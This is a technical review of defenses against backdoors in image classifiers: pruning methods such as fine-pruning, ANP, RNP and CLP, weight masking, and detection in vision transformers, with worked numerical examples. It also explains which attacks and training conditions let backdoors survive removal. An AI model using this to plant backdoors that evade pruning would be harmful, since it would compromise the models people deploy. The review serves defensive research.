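Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that fine-pruning failed in their test because WideResNet-16-1 has few neurons in its last convolutional layer, with 64 channels there compared with 512 in ResNet-18. With so few channels, the backdoor and the real task may have to share them, in which case deleting channels would not remove the backdoor without harming the real task. This could explain the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB failures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-34 also has 512 channels in its last layer and the backdoor survived in both ImageNet tests of that network.

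Sharing can also occur in larger layers. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, returned to the sunglasses attack that fine-pruning had defeated. (Garg co-developed fine-pruning.) They varied ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and random starting weights, and found a network in which clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-pruning left its ASR at 95.97%. In a GTSRB network with a Post-it note as the trigger, fine-pruning lowered the ASR only from 99.82% to 99.69%.

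Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that made the attacks effective, so these networks may be harder to repair than typical ones. The pruning-aware attack had shown that an attacker can force clean and backdoor behavior onto the same neurons. In these networks, the overlap arose without decoys, from ordinary training with different settings, so a victim who trains on poisoned data could produce it by accident.

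Li, Jiang and Yi looked for shared channels by deleting one filter at a time and measuring the change in loss on clean images with their correct labels and on stamped images with the attacker's label. If both losses rise, the filter was helping with both tasks. They found such filters, which they call hybrid, in ResNet-18 networks with BadNets patches and with other triggers. The number of hybrid filters depends on the chosen thresholds, because a tiny rise in both losses means little.

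A hybrid filter is a problem for any pruning method, but ranking channels by average clean activity can also delete useful channels before trigger channels. A channel that recognizes one of the 43 GTSRB signs might output 4 on that sign and 0 on all others, so with equal numbers of each sign its average would be 4/43, or 0.09. A trigger channel that outputs 0.2 on every clean sign and 8 on stamped ones would have a higher clean average, so the procedure would delete the useful channel first. If losing such useful channels uses up the permitted drop in accuracy, pruning stops before it reaches the trigger channel. The same would happen with a channel that detects some feature of the target class and also responds strongly to the stamp.

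Low poisoning rates may make the overlap worse. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) tested two newer pruning methods on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch on 25 training images (0.05%). One method reduced clean accuracy to 14.42% and the other to 56.32%. The paper conjectures that a low rate hides the backdoor neurons among the benign ones. A low rate can't explain the 99.98%, which Li and colleagues measured with 10% of the images poisoned.

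At 10%, a better ranking of channels can be enough to disable the backdoor. When Li, Jiang and Yi applied fine-pruning to their ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 81.45% and the ASR was still 25.31%. Four other pruning methods they tested, which choose channels by different criteria, all brought the ASR below 1.4% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. This network therefore had channels whose removal disabled the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, but average activity on clean images was a poor way to find them.

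## Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021): finding trigger neurons by disturbing their weights

A defender who has clean images can record how each neuron responds to them, and can also change the neurons slightly and watch how the predictions change. Wu and Wang found that small, carefully chosen changes make a backdoored network output the target class on photographs with no stamp. Their defense, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), is to find the neurons that cause this effect and delete them.

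### The target class without the stamp

To disturb a neuron, Wu and Wang multiply its weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ:

output = max(0, (1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must stay between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.4, a neuron's weights can grow or shrink by up to 40%. Within these bounds, Wu and Wang search for the combination of changes that most increases the loss on clean images. The word "adversarial" refers to this search for the worst case.

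Adversarial Neuron Pruning tested this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one was backdoored with a BadNets patch, and one was backdoored with a trigger that varies from image to image. At the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. Most of their errors were predictions of the target class, airplane, whereas the clean network's errors tended toward other classes, such as cat.

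This sensitivity comes mainly from the backdoor rather than from unbalanced training data. Relabeling left the poisoned training set with 7,250 images labeled "airplane" and 4,750 in each other class, so a disturbed network might predict "airplane" because it was the most common label. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, using extra real airplane photographs. Its error rate under disturbance was close to that of the ordinary clean network. They also disturbed a network whose attacker had put the trigger only on airplanes, which keeps the classes balanced, and most of its errors were still "airplane".

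### What the method minimizes

ANP gives each neuron a mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. (It has nothing to do with the mask that positions a stamp.) All masks start at 1. Training then adjusts them to minimize

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the average loss on the clean images and the maximum is over every δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term is the loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst disturbance. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the disturbed loss counts four times as much as the undisturbed one. Turning down a trigger neuron barely affects the first term but greatly reduces the second. Turning down a neuron that the real task needs usually increases both.

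Because computing the exact worst case for every batch would be slow, Wu and Wang approximate it. They start from random values of δ and ξ, take one gradient step that increases the loss, and clip the result to the allowed range. Then they update the masks. After 2,000 batches, they prune every neuron with a mask below 0.2 by setting its weights to zero, and return the others to full strength. They keep the biases and do no fine-tuning.

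ResNet-18's batch normalization layers rescale each channel after the convolution, which can cancel a change to the convolution's weights. In such networks, ANP instead disturbs and masks the scale and shift that batch normalization applies.

### One step with three neurons

The table shows how an invented layer with three neurons and two classes, frog and airplane, responds to a clean picture of a frog.

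| Neuron | Weighted input w·x | Bias | Output | Points per unit of output | Output under worst disturbance | Mask after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 for frog | 2.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 for frog | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 for airplane | 2.2 | 0.56 |

Without the stamp, frog scores 6 and airplane scores 2, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.018. Neuron C is the trigger neuron. The stamp raises its weighted input to 8 and its output to 7, so airplane scores 14 while frog scores 6.

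With ε = 0.4, the worst disturbance shrinks A's weights, B's weights and C's negative bias by 40%, and increases C's weights by 40%. C's output is now 1.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 2.2. Airplane scores higher, 4.4 to 3.6, although the image has no stamp, and the loss rises to 1.17.

The defender minimizes 0.2 × 0.018 + 0.8 × 1.17, or 0.94. The slope of this sum is −2.2 with respect to A's mask, −1.1 for B's and +2.2 for C's. Each mask moves against its slope by 0.2 times the slope, where 0.2 is the learning rate Wu and Wang used. The masks of A and B would increase, but they are already at their maximum of 1. C's mask falls by 0.44, to 0.56. If the defender recomputes the worst case and repeats the step, C's mask drops below 0.2 on the fifth step. Once C is pruned, a stamped frog scores 6 for frog and 0 for airplane.

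### Deleting without retraining

Wu and Wang tested ANP on a ResNet-18 backdoored with a 3 by 3 checkerboard patch, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.97% to 0.45% and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 90.20%, averaged over five runs. Fine-pruning kept more clean accuracy on the same network (92.18%) but left a higher ASR.

Unlike fine-pruning, ANP only deletes neurons, so the deletions must account for the whole drop in ASR.

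Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, treating each channel as a neuron. The ASR became low once they had deleted about 5% of them, or roughly 240. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, deleting two of 48 convolutional channels lowered the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43%, while clean accuracy only fell from 99.34% to 99.04%. These two channels were in the second convolutional layer, whereas the stamp filters in the *BadNets* digit networks were in the first.

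Wu and Wang also learned masks without disturbing the weights, by setting α to 1. No mask came close to zero, but deleting the 5% of neurons with the lowest masks still removed the backdoor. Clean accuracy began to fall substantially at about the same percentage. So the clean loss alone gives trigger neurons somewhat lower masks, and the disturbance helps separate them from useful neurons.

### Trigger neurons that are active on clean images

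In the invented layer, trigger neuron C is twice as active on the clean frog image as useful neuron B, so pruning the least active neurons first would delete B before C. ANP deletes C because amplifying it damages the prediction, no matter how active C was beforehand.

Wu and Wang explain their finding by assuming that trigger neurons are almost dormant on clean images. Their method doesn't need this assumption, and it can even miss a neuron that is completely dormant. Suppose C's weighted input on clean images were −4 instead of 2. The most favorable 40% disturbance would raise its total input from −5 to −3, so its output would remain zero. A disturbance of this size exposes neurons that are already active or just below their threshold.

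There is some evidence that trigger neurons are often active in this way. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored PreAct-ResNet18. The neurons their method tied most closely to the backdoor tended to have larger activations on clean images as well as stamped ones.

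ANP can still miss trigger neurons. Li, Jiang and Yi argue that amplifying a few strong ones is enough to raise the loss sharply, so the search can miss weaker ones and the hybrid filters that serve both the clean and backdoor tasks. This weakness shows up against feature collision, an attack that optimizes poisoned images to produce nearly the same internal features as clean ones. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* reports that ANP deleted 199 neurons from a network with this backdoor and left an attack success rate of 74.75%. Li, Jiang and Yi measured 77.42% in their own test.

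Searching more thoroughly for the worst-case disturbance can also weaken the defense. Wu and Wang varied the number of gradient steps against an attack that blends random noise into the whole image. At ε = 0.4, the defense deleted 233 neurons with one step, leaving an ASR of 0.46%. With ten steps, it deleted 296 neurons, but the ASR was 31.34%. Wu and Wang suggest that a large disturbance makes too many neurons look suspicious. At ε = 0.1, going from one step to ten instead reduced the ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. High sensitivity therefore helps identify trigger neurons, but ordinary neurons can be sensitive too.

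### Unlearning the clean task first

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), introduced in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, disturbs the network much more. The defender first trains all the network's weights to increase the loss on clean images, until accuracy falls to about 10%, the level of random guessing. They then freeze these weights and learn a mask between 0 and 1 for each filter, this time to reduce the loss. Finally, they delete the filters with low masks from the original network.

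The damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the target class. Masks can only turn filters down, so one way to recover accuracy is to turn down the filters that push images toward that class. The RNP paper instead argues that unlearning leaves the trigger neurons almost unchanged, and that recovery then reuses them to replace lost clean features. Lin and colleagues found evidence against the first claim. When they unlearned clean images, activations on stamped images rose, while activations on clean images changed only slightly. The neurons whose weights changed most also tended to be the ones that changed most when the network unlearned stamped images instead.

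Both stages are necessary. Against a BadNets patch on a ResNet-18, learning masks without first unlearning left the ASR at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 40.5%. The full RNP method, using 500 clean images, reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.20% and clean accuracy from 93.40% to 92.22%. It deleted 41 neurons, compared with 94 for ANP on the same network, which reached an ASR of 0.53% and clean accuracy of 91.61%. RNP also reduced the ASR of the feature collision attack to 1.80%.

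For a BadNets patch in a ResNet-18, the number of deleted neurons was about 240, 94 or 41, depending on the method and the experiment. As with fine-pruning, this is not a count of the neurons that carry the backdoor. In one network, though, deleting 41 neurons, less than 1% of the total, was enough to disable the backdoor.

### Ten clean images

ANP needs enough clean images to tell a trigger neuron from a useful one. Wu and Wang report an ASR of 0.45% and a clean accuracy of 86.62% with 50 images. That ASR and its standard deviation are identical to their result for 500 images, so it may be a copying error. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) also found that 50 images were enough for ANP to remove a BadNets patch from a ResNet-18. With ten images, one per class, ANP failed. It relies on the disturbed network favoring the target class,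 but the network's predictions were spread over all the classes.

Chai and Chen's alternative, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), disturbs the images instead of the neurons. It searches for a single pattern, limited in total size, that increases the loss when added to all the clean images. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. AWM then learns masks that keep the loss low both with and without the pattern, while a penalty pushes the masks toward zero. Each weight has its own mask, and partly masked weights stay that way, so there is no pruning threshold.

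| Defense with ten clean images | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.83 | 97.90 |
| ANP | 60.35 | 32.83 |
| AWM | 76.46 | 8.98 |

Chai and Chen expect an ASR of about 10% from a network without a backdoor. By that standard, AWM removed this backdoor completely, but accuracy fell by 11 points. In a separate comparison with ten images, simply replacing ANP's neuron masks with weight masks reduced its ASR from 34.38% to 10.16% and raised its accuracy from 53.26% to 73.34%. AWM's success is weak evidence about how many neurons carry a backdoor, because AWM can weaken individual weights anywhere in the network.

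Even with 5,000 clean images, ANP reduced the accuracy of a small VGG network with six convolutional layers from 85.98% to 77.34%. Chai and Chen attribute this to the network's size, because deleting one channel removes a larger part of what a small network has learned. In the RNP experiments, ANP also reduced the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a lightweight design, from 76.74% to 34.31%, while RNP reduced it to 65.62%.

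### Low poisoning rates and the choice of threshold

Both pruning methods do worse when the attacker poisons fewer images. The next table gives results from *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images.

| Poisoning rate | ANP clean accuracy (%) | ANP ASR (%) | RNP clean accuracy (%) | RNP ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.61 | 0.53 | 92.22 | 0.20 |
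| 5% | 78.83 | 1.63 | 90.26 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 59.42 | 75.80 | 84.80 | 5.29 |

At 1% poisoning, ANP greatly reduced accuracy on clean images and left most of the backdoor in place. Some of its accuracy loss in the 5% row probably comes from differences in training or settings, because Wu and Wang poisoned about the same share of images and kept 90.20% accuracy.

The pruning threshold is one such setting. Wu and Wang found that any value from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for four architectures, although for one of them, MobileNet-V2, they had to halve ε. For RNP, the choice can decide whether the defense works at all:

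| RNP threshold | Neurons deleted | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 100 | 93.39 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81 | 92.80 |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.2 | 92.22 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0 | 91.17 |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0 | 86.92 |

Between thresholds of 0.65 and 0.70, the ASR collapses while clean accuracy, the only one of the two a defender can see, changes by just 0.58 points. The RNP paper recommends pruning until accuracy has dropped by about two points, which here would mean stopping between 0.70 and 0.75, after the backdoor is gone. It also recommends thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7, but a threshold of 0.5 had no effect on this backdoor. Good values also seem to vary between datasets. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) used RNP with a threshold of 0.7 for CIFAR-10, 0.95 for GTSRB and 0.1 for TinyImageNet.

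Published results can hide this difficulty. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold using the ASR on the test set, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. With thresholds chosen this way, ANP removed a BadNets patch backdoor from all 11 of their networks and lowered the accuracy of those networks' almost unpoisoned twins by an average of 2.49 points. When Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds without using the ASR, the twins' average drop in accuracy grew to 6.44 points.

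## Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (2022): measuring how strongly each channel reacts to the stamp

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the channels and measures the effect on the predictions. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) instead added the stamp to the image and recorded how much each channel's output changed. A defender who doesn't have the stamp can't do this, so the researchers also looked for a substitute measure that requires only the model's weights.

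### Comparing each channel with and without the stamp

The measure is called trigger-activated change, or TAC. A researcher runs each test image through the network twice, once plain and once stamped, and compares the channel's two maps:

TAC = average over test images of ‖map on the plain image − map on the stamped image‖

The double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm. This invented example has two test images and two channels, whose maps have four entries each.

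| Channel | Image | Map on plain image | Map on stamped image | Norm of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frog | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 3.2 | 0.2 |
| A | Ship | 1, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2.3, 1.4 | 0.5 |
| B | Frog | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 5 |
| B | Ship | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 3 |

Channel A has a TAC of (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35. Channel B has a TAC of (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, although it is much less active on the plain images.

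Zheng and colleagues calculated TAC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch. They plotted it for every channel in 20 convolutional layers, including three on shortcut connections. In some layers, certain channels had a far higher TAC than the rest. The paper doesn't count these channels or list the layers, so it gives only general support for the claim that a few channels stand out.

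TAC requires stamped copies of the images, so it is a research measure and not a defense. A channel with a high TAC also may not contribute to the attack, because Zheng and colleagues define TAC on the output before ReLU. A channel that goes from −5 to −1 has changed by 4, but the next layer receives zero both times.

Deleting a channel tests its contribution directly. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second paper by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), defines a backdoor neuron by how much deleting it lowers the loss on stamped images with their correct labels. This loss can show a channel's contribution even when the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't change. Suppose a stamped frog's airplane score is 15 points ahead of its frog score, and two channels contribute 10 points each to that lead. Deleting one of them lowers the loss from about 15 to about 5, but the network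 still classifies the image as an airplane.

The second paper also compares neuron outputs in a backdoored ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without the trigger. An ordinary neuron's outputs had nearly the same distribution in both cases, while a typical backdoor neuron's outputs formed two separate groups. The batch normalization layers reflect this difference because they store each channel's average output over the training data, including the poisoned images. If a channel averages 0.2 on clean images and 5.2 on stamped ones, and 10% of the training images are stamped, the stored average is 0.7. A defender who has only clean images would measure 0.2 and could notice the mismatch.

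### Limiting how far a channel can move

The substitute that needs no images is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A 3 by 3 patch changes at most 27 color values in an image. If these values run from 0 to 1, the stamp moves the image by at most √27, or about 5.2. It can change a channel with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 by at most 0.52, and one with a constant of 2 by at most 10.4. A channel that reacts strongly to a small stamp must therefore have a fairly high constant.

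Calculating the exact constant is difficult, but an upper bound follows from four facts:

1. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.
2. The matrix can stretch the remaining difference by at most its spectral norm, σ(W), which is defined as the largest such factor.
3. ReLU never moves two values farther apart.
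4. When layers follow one another, their stretching factors multiply.

For channel k in layer l, the last factor involves only that channel's own weights, w_k:

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

Suppose the first layer has a spectral norm of 2, and a second-layer channel has weights 3 and 4. Their norm is 5, so the channel's bound is 10. Another channel in the same layer, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, has a bound of 2.

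Both bounds contain the same factor of 2 from the first layer. Channels in one layer always share the factors from earlier layers, so Zheng and colleagues compare them by their own weights alone. (The formula ignores ResNet-18's shortcut connections, but the channels in a layer share the effect of those too.)

Batch normalization changes a channel's effective weights by dividing its output by a stored standard deviation and multiplying it by a learned scale, so the calculation must include both numbers. If the weights have a norm of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the scale is 1.5, the effective norm is 3.

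For convolutional filters, Zheng and colleagues use a faster approximation. They arrange a filter's weights in a matrix, with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter, and calculate the matrix's spectral norm. The result can be lower than the filter's true stretching factor, so it is a score for ranking channels rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

The bound also covers every possible change to the image, so a channel that reacts strongly to some useful edge or texture can have a high bound without reacting to the stamp. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the bound can stand in for TAC. Zheng and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two in the BadNets network, where most channels with extreme TAC also had abnormally high bounds. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient.

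### Deleting the outliers in each layer

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) calculates the score of every channel in a layer and deletes a channel if

score > layer mean + u × layer standard deviation

The defender chooses u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. Each layer needs its own threshold because typical scores differ widely between layers. In their plots, the axis for the bound extends to 30 in the last convolutional layer and to 10 or less in all the others.

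In a layer of 64 channels, for example, half of the ordinary channels might score 0.8, the other half 1.2, and every trigger channel 3.

| Trigger channels | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold at u = 3 | Threshold at u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.40 | 2.26 | 3.06 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 3.31 | 4.69 |

With two trigger channels, CLP deletes both at u = 3 and neither at u = 5. With eight trigger channels, it deletes none at either setting, because those channels raise the mean and standard deviation.

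This limit applies to any layer because, by Cantelli's inequality, at most 1 / (1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. CLP can delete at most a tenth of a layer at u = 3, or 6 of 64 channels, and at most 1 in 26 channels at u = 5, or just under 4%. It can therefore miss a backdoor that is spread over many similar channels. But if CLP removes a backdoor, deleting a small share of each layer's channels was enough to disable it, since CLP does no fine-tuning.

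### Success in the first tests and failures in a later one

With a 3 by 3 patch on CIFAR-10 and a 10% poisoning rate, CLP reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.38%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.86% to 93.46%. On Tiny ImageNet, where it could delete at most 4% of each layer, it reduced the ASR from 99.89% to 0.61% and lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points. These results are stronger evidence for a concentrated backdoor than the scatter plots are.

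CLP also reduced the ASR of an all-to-all backdoor from 93.89% to 1.06%, while fine-pruning left it at 66.82%. In tests of the ordinary BadNets attack at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, CLP kept the ASR at or below 6.42%. Pruning a ResNet-18 took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Zheng and colleagues also report better average results for CLP than for ANP, but that comparison is doubtful. For three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, including BadNets, the accuracy and ASR reported for ANP match those for neural attention distillation to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

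The right value of u depends on the network, and a defender who has no images can't test whether a value works. As u fell, the ASR usually dropped well before clean accuracy did, leaving a range of values that worked. Values between 3 and 4 suited most of the convolutional networks in the comparison, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the others. Near u = 0, CLP deletes every channel with an above-average score. The damaged network then sometimes assigned every input to the target class, which returned the ASR to 100%.

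Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested CLP again in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* and got much worse results. They used u = 3 throughout, and their BadNets stamp was a picture of a sunflower. In every case below, the ASR was at least 99.89% before pruning.

| Test | Network | u | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | ASR after (%) |
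|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 93.86, 93.46 | 1.38 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5 | 62.99, 62.94 | 0.61 |
| Iwahana and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 93.81, 91.30 | 33.10 |
| Iwahana and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 3 | 91.48, 63.83 | 9.33 |
| Iwahana and colleagues, GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 3 | 95.08, 93.74 | 92.98 |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 3 | 61.98, 35.09 | 0.25 |

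The lower u may explain the loss of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but it can't explain the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results for ResNet-18, where CLP left part or nearly all of the backdoor in place. Differences in the stamp or the training recipe may have produced trigger channels with less unusual weights, or too many trigger channels for a rule that looks for outliers. A strong correlation between the bound and TAC in one network doesn't guarantee that the bound can be used to find the trigger channels in another.

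### Estimating the change without the stamp

Iwahana and colleagues propose a different substitute for TAC. It applies only to the values that the network's final layer turns into class scores. If a defender knew how the stamp changes these values, they could add the same change to the values produced by clean images and train the network to ignore it.

The method assumes that the stamp's effect is close to the smallest change that sends every clean image to the target class. For a candidate class k, it looks for the smallest vector s that satisfies

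(w_k − w_j) · (s + x) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image. Here x is the vector of values the image sends to the final layer, and w_k and w_j are that layer's weights for the two classes. The condition means that class k scores at least as high as class j after the change. (The method leaves out the constants that the final layer adds to the scores.)

Only the most resistant image matters for each competing class. With the 2,500 clean images and ten classes used for CIFAR-10, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine. A standard solver can then find the smallest s exactly.

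Suppose a classifier has two classes and two channels, w_airplane − w_frog is (−1, 3), and the frog score leads by 10 points in the most resistant image. The smallest change in the channels that closes the gap is (−1, 3), because (−1)(−1) + 3 × 3 = 10. This suggests that the stamp mainly raises the second channel. The estimate uses no stamped images, so it could be wrong if the real stamp produces the same class through a larger change.

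The defender repeats the search for each class and picks the one that needs an unusually small change. Iwahana and colleagues measure each change's size in standard deviations from the average over all classes. In the BadNets networks, the target class was at −2.35 for CIFAR-10, −2.77 for GTSRB and −6.39 for Tiny ImageNet. The lowest values in clean networks were −1.48, −1.52 and −2.45. Thresholds of −2, −2 and −3.5 separated the BadNets networks from the clean ones, but a defender would need to know a suitable threshold for each dataset.

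They report that the estimate for the target class closely resembled the true TAC. Across all three datasets, it identified the highest-TAC neurons more consistently than existing methods, including CLP and ANP.

The defense then fine-tunes the network on clean images, with and without the estimated change, always using the correct labels. On Tiny ImageNet, this reduced the BadNets ASR from 99.97% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.98% to 56.33%. For the other two datasets, the next table compares this fine-tuning with pruning the channels that the estimate ranks highest. It gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

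| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 (93.81) | 100.00 (95.08) |
| Pruning | 37.74 (88.87) | 0.30 (94.51) |
| Pruning, then ordinary fine-tuning | 100.00 (93.66) | 98.81 (95.08) |
| Fine-tuning with the estimated change | 10.88 (92.03) | 6.78 (94.27) |

On GTSRB, pruning alone almost eliminated the backdoor, but fine-tuning on clean images then brought it back. The earlier layers may still have detected the stamp, which would have let fine-tuning create a new path from them to the target class. Pruning can therefore disable a backdoor without removing everything the network has learned about the stamp.

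The full defense's success is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the BadNets ASR still fell when Iwahana and colleagues used the change for a randomly chosen class at each training step. It fell to 16.13% on CIFAR-10, 7.68% on GTSRB and 0.25% on Tiny ImageNet. Much of the benefit may come from training the network to resist such changes in general.

### Stamps in vision transformers

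Vision transformers have no stack of convolutional channels, and there is little evidence about where they encode patch triggers.

The best causal evidence comes from Karayalçin and colleagues, who removed the trigger direction from the weights. The attack success rate fell below 5% for every attack, including patches, except one that blends a picture into the whole image. But a direction can mix many neurons, so this doesn't show that only a few neurons carry the backdoor.

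They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, as CLP does in convolutional networks. Their detector measures how strongly the early layers write along the directions that the final layer uses to recognize each class. It easily detected two attacks whose subtle triggers cover the whole image, but it did not work at all for patches. The failure on patches fits their finding that patch information reaches the class token, the vector used for the final prediction, only in later layers.

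Each attention head assigns weights to the image's tiles, which determine how much information the class token takes from each tile. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that different heads usually focus on different parts of a clean image, but nearly all of them focus on a conspicuous patch. They measure this with the average cosine similarity between the heads' weights, which is 1 when the heads divide their attention identically. For example, if two heads assign an image's four tiles weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), their similarity is 0.31. If a stamp on the fourth tile changes both sets of weights to (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), their similarity rises to 1.

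This score alone identified all stamped images in two attacks and 90.4% in a third, while flagging between 0.02% and 4.22% of clean images. The difference between clean and stamped images tended to peak in deeper layers. In these attacks, then, nearly all the heads in a layer reacted to the patch, unlike in the convolutional networks, where a few outlying channels did.

However, all three attacks used patches that the attacker had optimized, so a plain BadNets square might draw less attention. In one attack, the attacker had changed only the final classification layer, but heads in the unchanged earlier layers still focused on the patch. Their agreement therefore can't by itself locate a backdoor. Huang and colleagues also didn't disable any heads to test whether the attack depended on them.

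*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that a defense based partly on channel pruning works in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, even when only 0.1% of the data is available as clean images. Before pruning, the defense uses these images to widen the gap between the target class and the other classes, so its success doesn't show that the deleted channels alone carried the backdoor.

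## Backdoor learning curves (2021): why a stamp is easy to learn

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how easily a classifier learns a backdoor. They gave the stamped images almost no weight in training, then gradually increased that weight and tracked the loss on stamped test images.

### Raising the weight of the stamped images

Their training objective has three parts:

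loss on clean images + β · loss on poisoned images + λ · penalty on large weights

The poisoned images have no effect on training at β = 0 and their full effect at β = 1. The regularization penalty is typically the sum of the squared weights, and a large λ keeps the classifier simple. For each β, Cinà and colleagues find the best weights and measure the loss on stamped test images with the attacker's labels. The backdoor learning curve plots this loss against β.

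Each point on this curve comes from a classifier trained with a different β, not from a different time in training. A steep curve therefore means that the classifier learns the stamp even when the poisoned images have little weight. The curve doesn't show whether the loss on those images also falls in the first few epochs, but the loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* do.

Most of the experiments used simple classifiers, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, on two-class problems with 1,500 training images. The trigger was a 3 by 3 patch on MNIST and an 8 by 8 patch on CIFAR-10. The curve fell faster when there were more poisoned images, when the patch was twice as wide and tall, and when λ was smaller. The loss on clean test images barely changed for sufficiently flexible classifiers. Under strong regularization, some classifiers kept high clean accuracy but did not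 learn the backdoor.

A linear classifier shows why a larger patch helps. Suppose the stamp must raise the target class's score by 6 points, and each stamped pixel goes from 0 to 1. With nine pixels, each needs a weight of 2/3, and the squared weights sum to 4. With 36 pixels, each needs a weight of 1/6, and the squared weights sum to 1. The larger stamp therefore has the same effect with a quarter of the penalty on squared weights.

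Cinà and colleagues also measured how far the weights move as β rises. One measure, ρ, is the length of the weight vector. The other, ν, is its change of direction from the clean classifier:

ν = ½ · (1 − cosine of the angle between the old and new weights)

If a clean classifier has weights (3, 0) and learning the stamp changes them to (3, 4), ρ rises from 3 to 5. The cosine between the old and new weight vectors is 0.6, so ν is 0.2. ρ generally grew as linear classifiers learned the backdoor, and in the examples that Cinà and colleagues plotted, the weights under the patch became large. More flexible support vector machines could learn the backdoor without such growth. Both measures apply only to these simple classifiers, because the effect of a weight in a deep network depends on its layer.

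The evidence from deep networks is more limited and doesn't involve patches. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNets on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a trigger pattern that covers the whole image. They summarized each curve by its slope at β = 0, rescaled so that 1 is the steepest possible descent. A ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs had a slope of 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poisoning, which corresponds to a loss reduction of about 1.4 between β = 0 and β = 0.01. But the final attack success rate (ASR) was 41.6% at 5% poisoning and 88.0% at 15%, so a steep initial slope doesn't guarantee a successful backdoor.

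### A weak object feature and a perfect trigger

An invented example with two features shows the difference between how well a classifier can eventually fit the stamp and how quickly it starts to learn it. The label is +1 or −1, and +1 is the target class. Each image has an object feature, also +1 or −1, which agrees with the label on 60% of clean images. The trigger feature is 1 on stamped images, which are all labeled +1, and 0 on clean images. The object feature is +1 on half of the stamped images and −1 on the other half, so it doesn't help predict their label.

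Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

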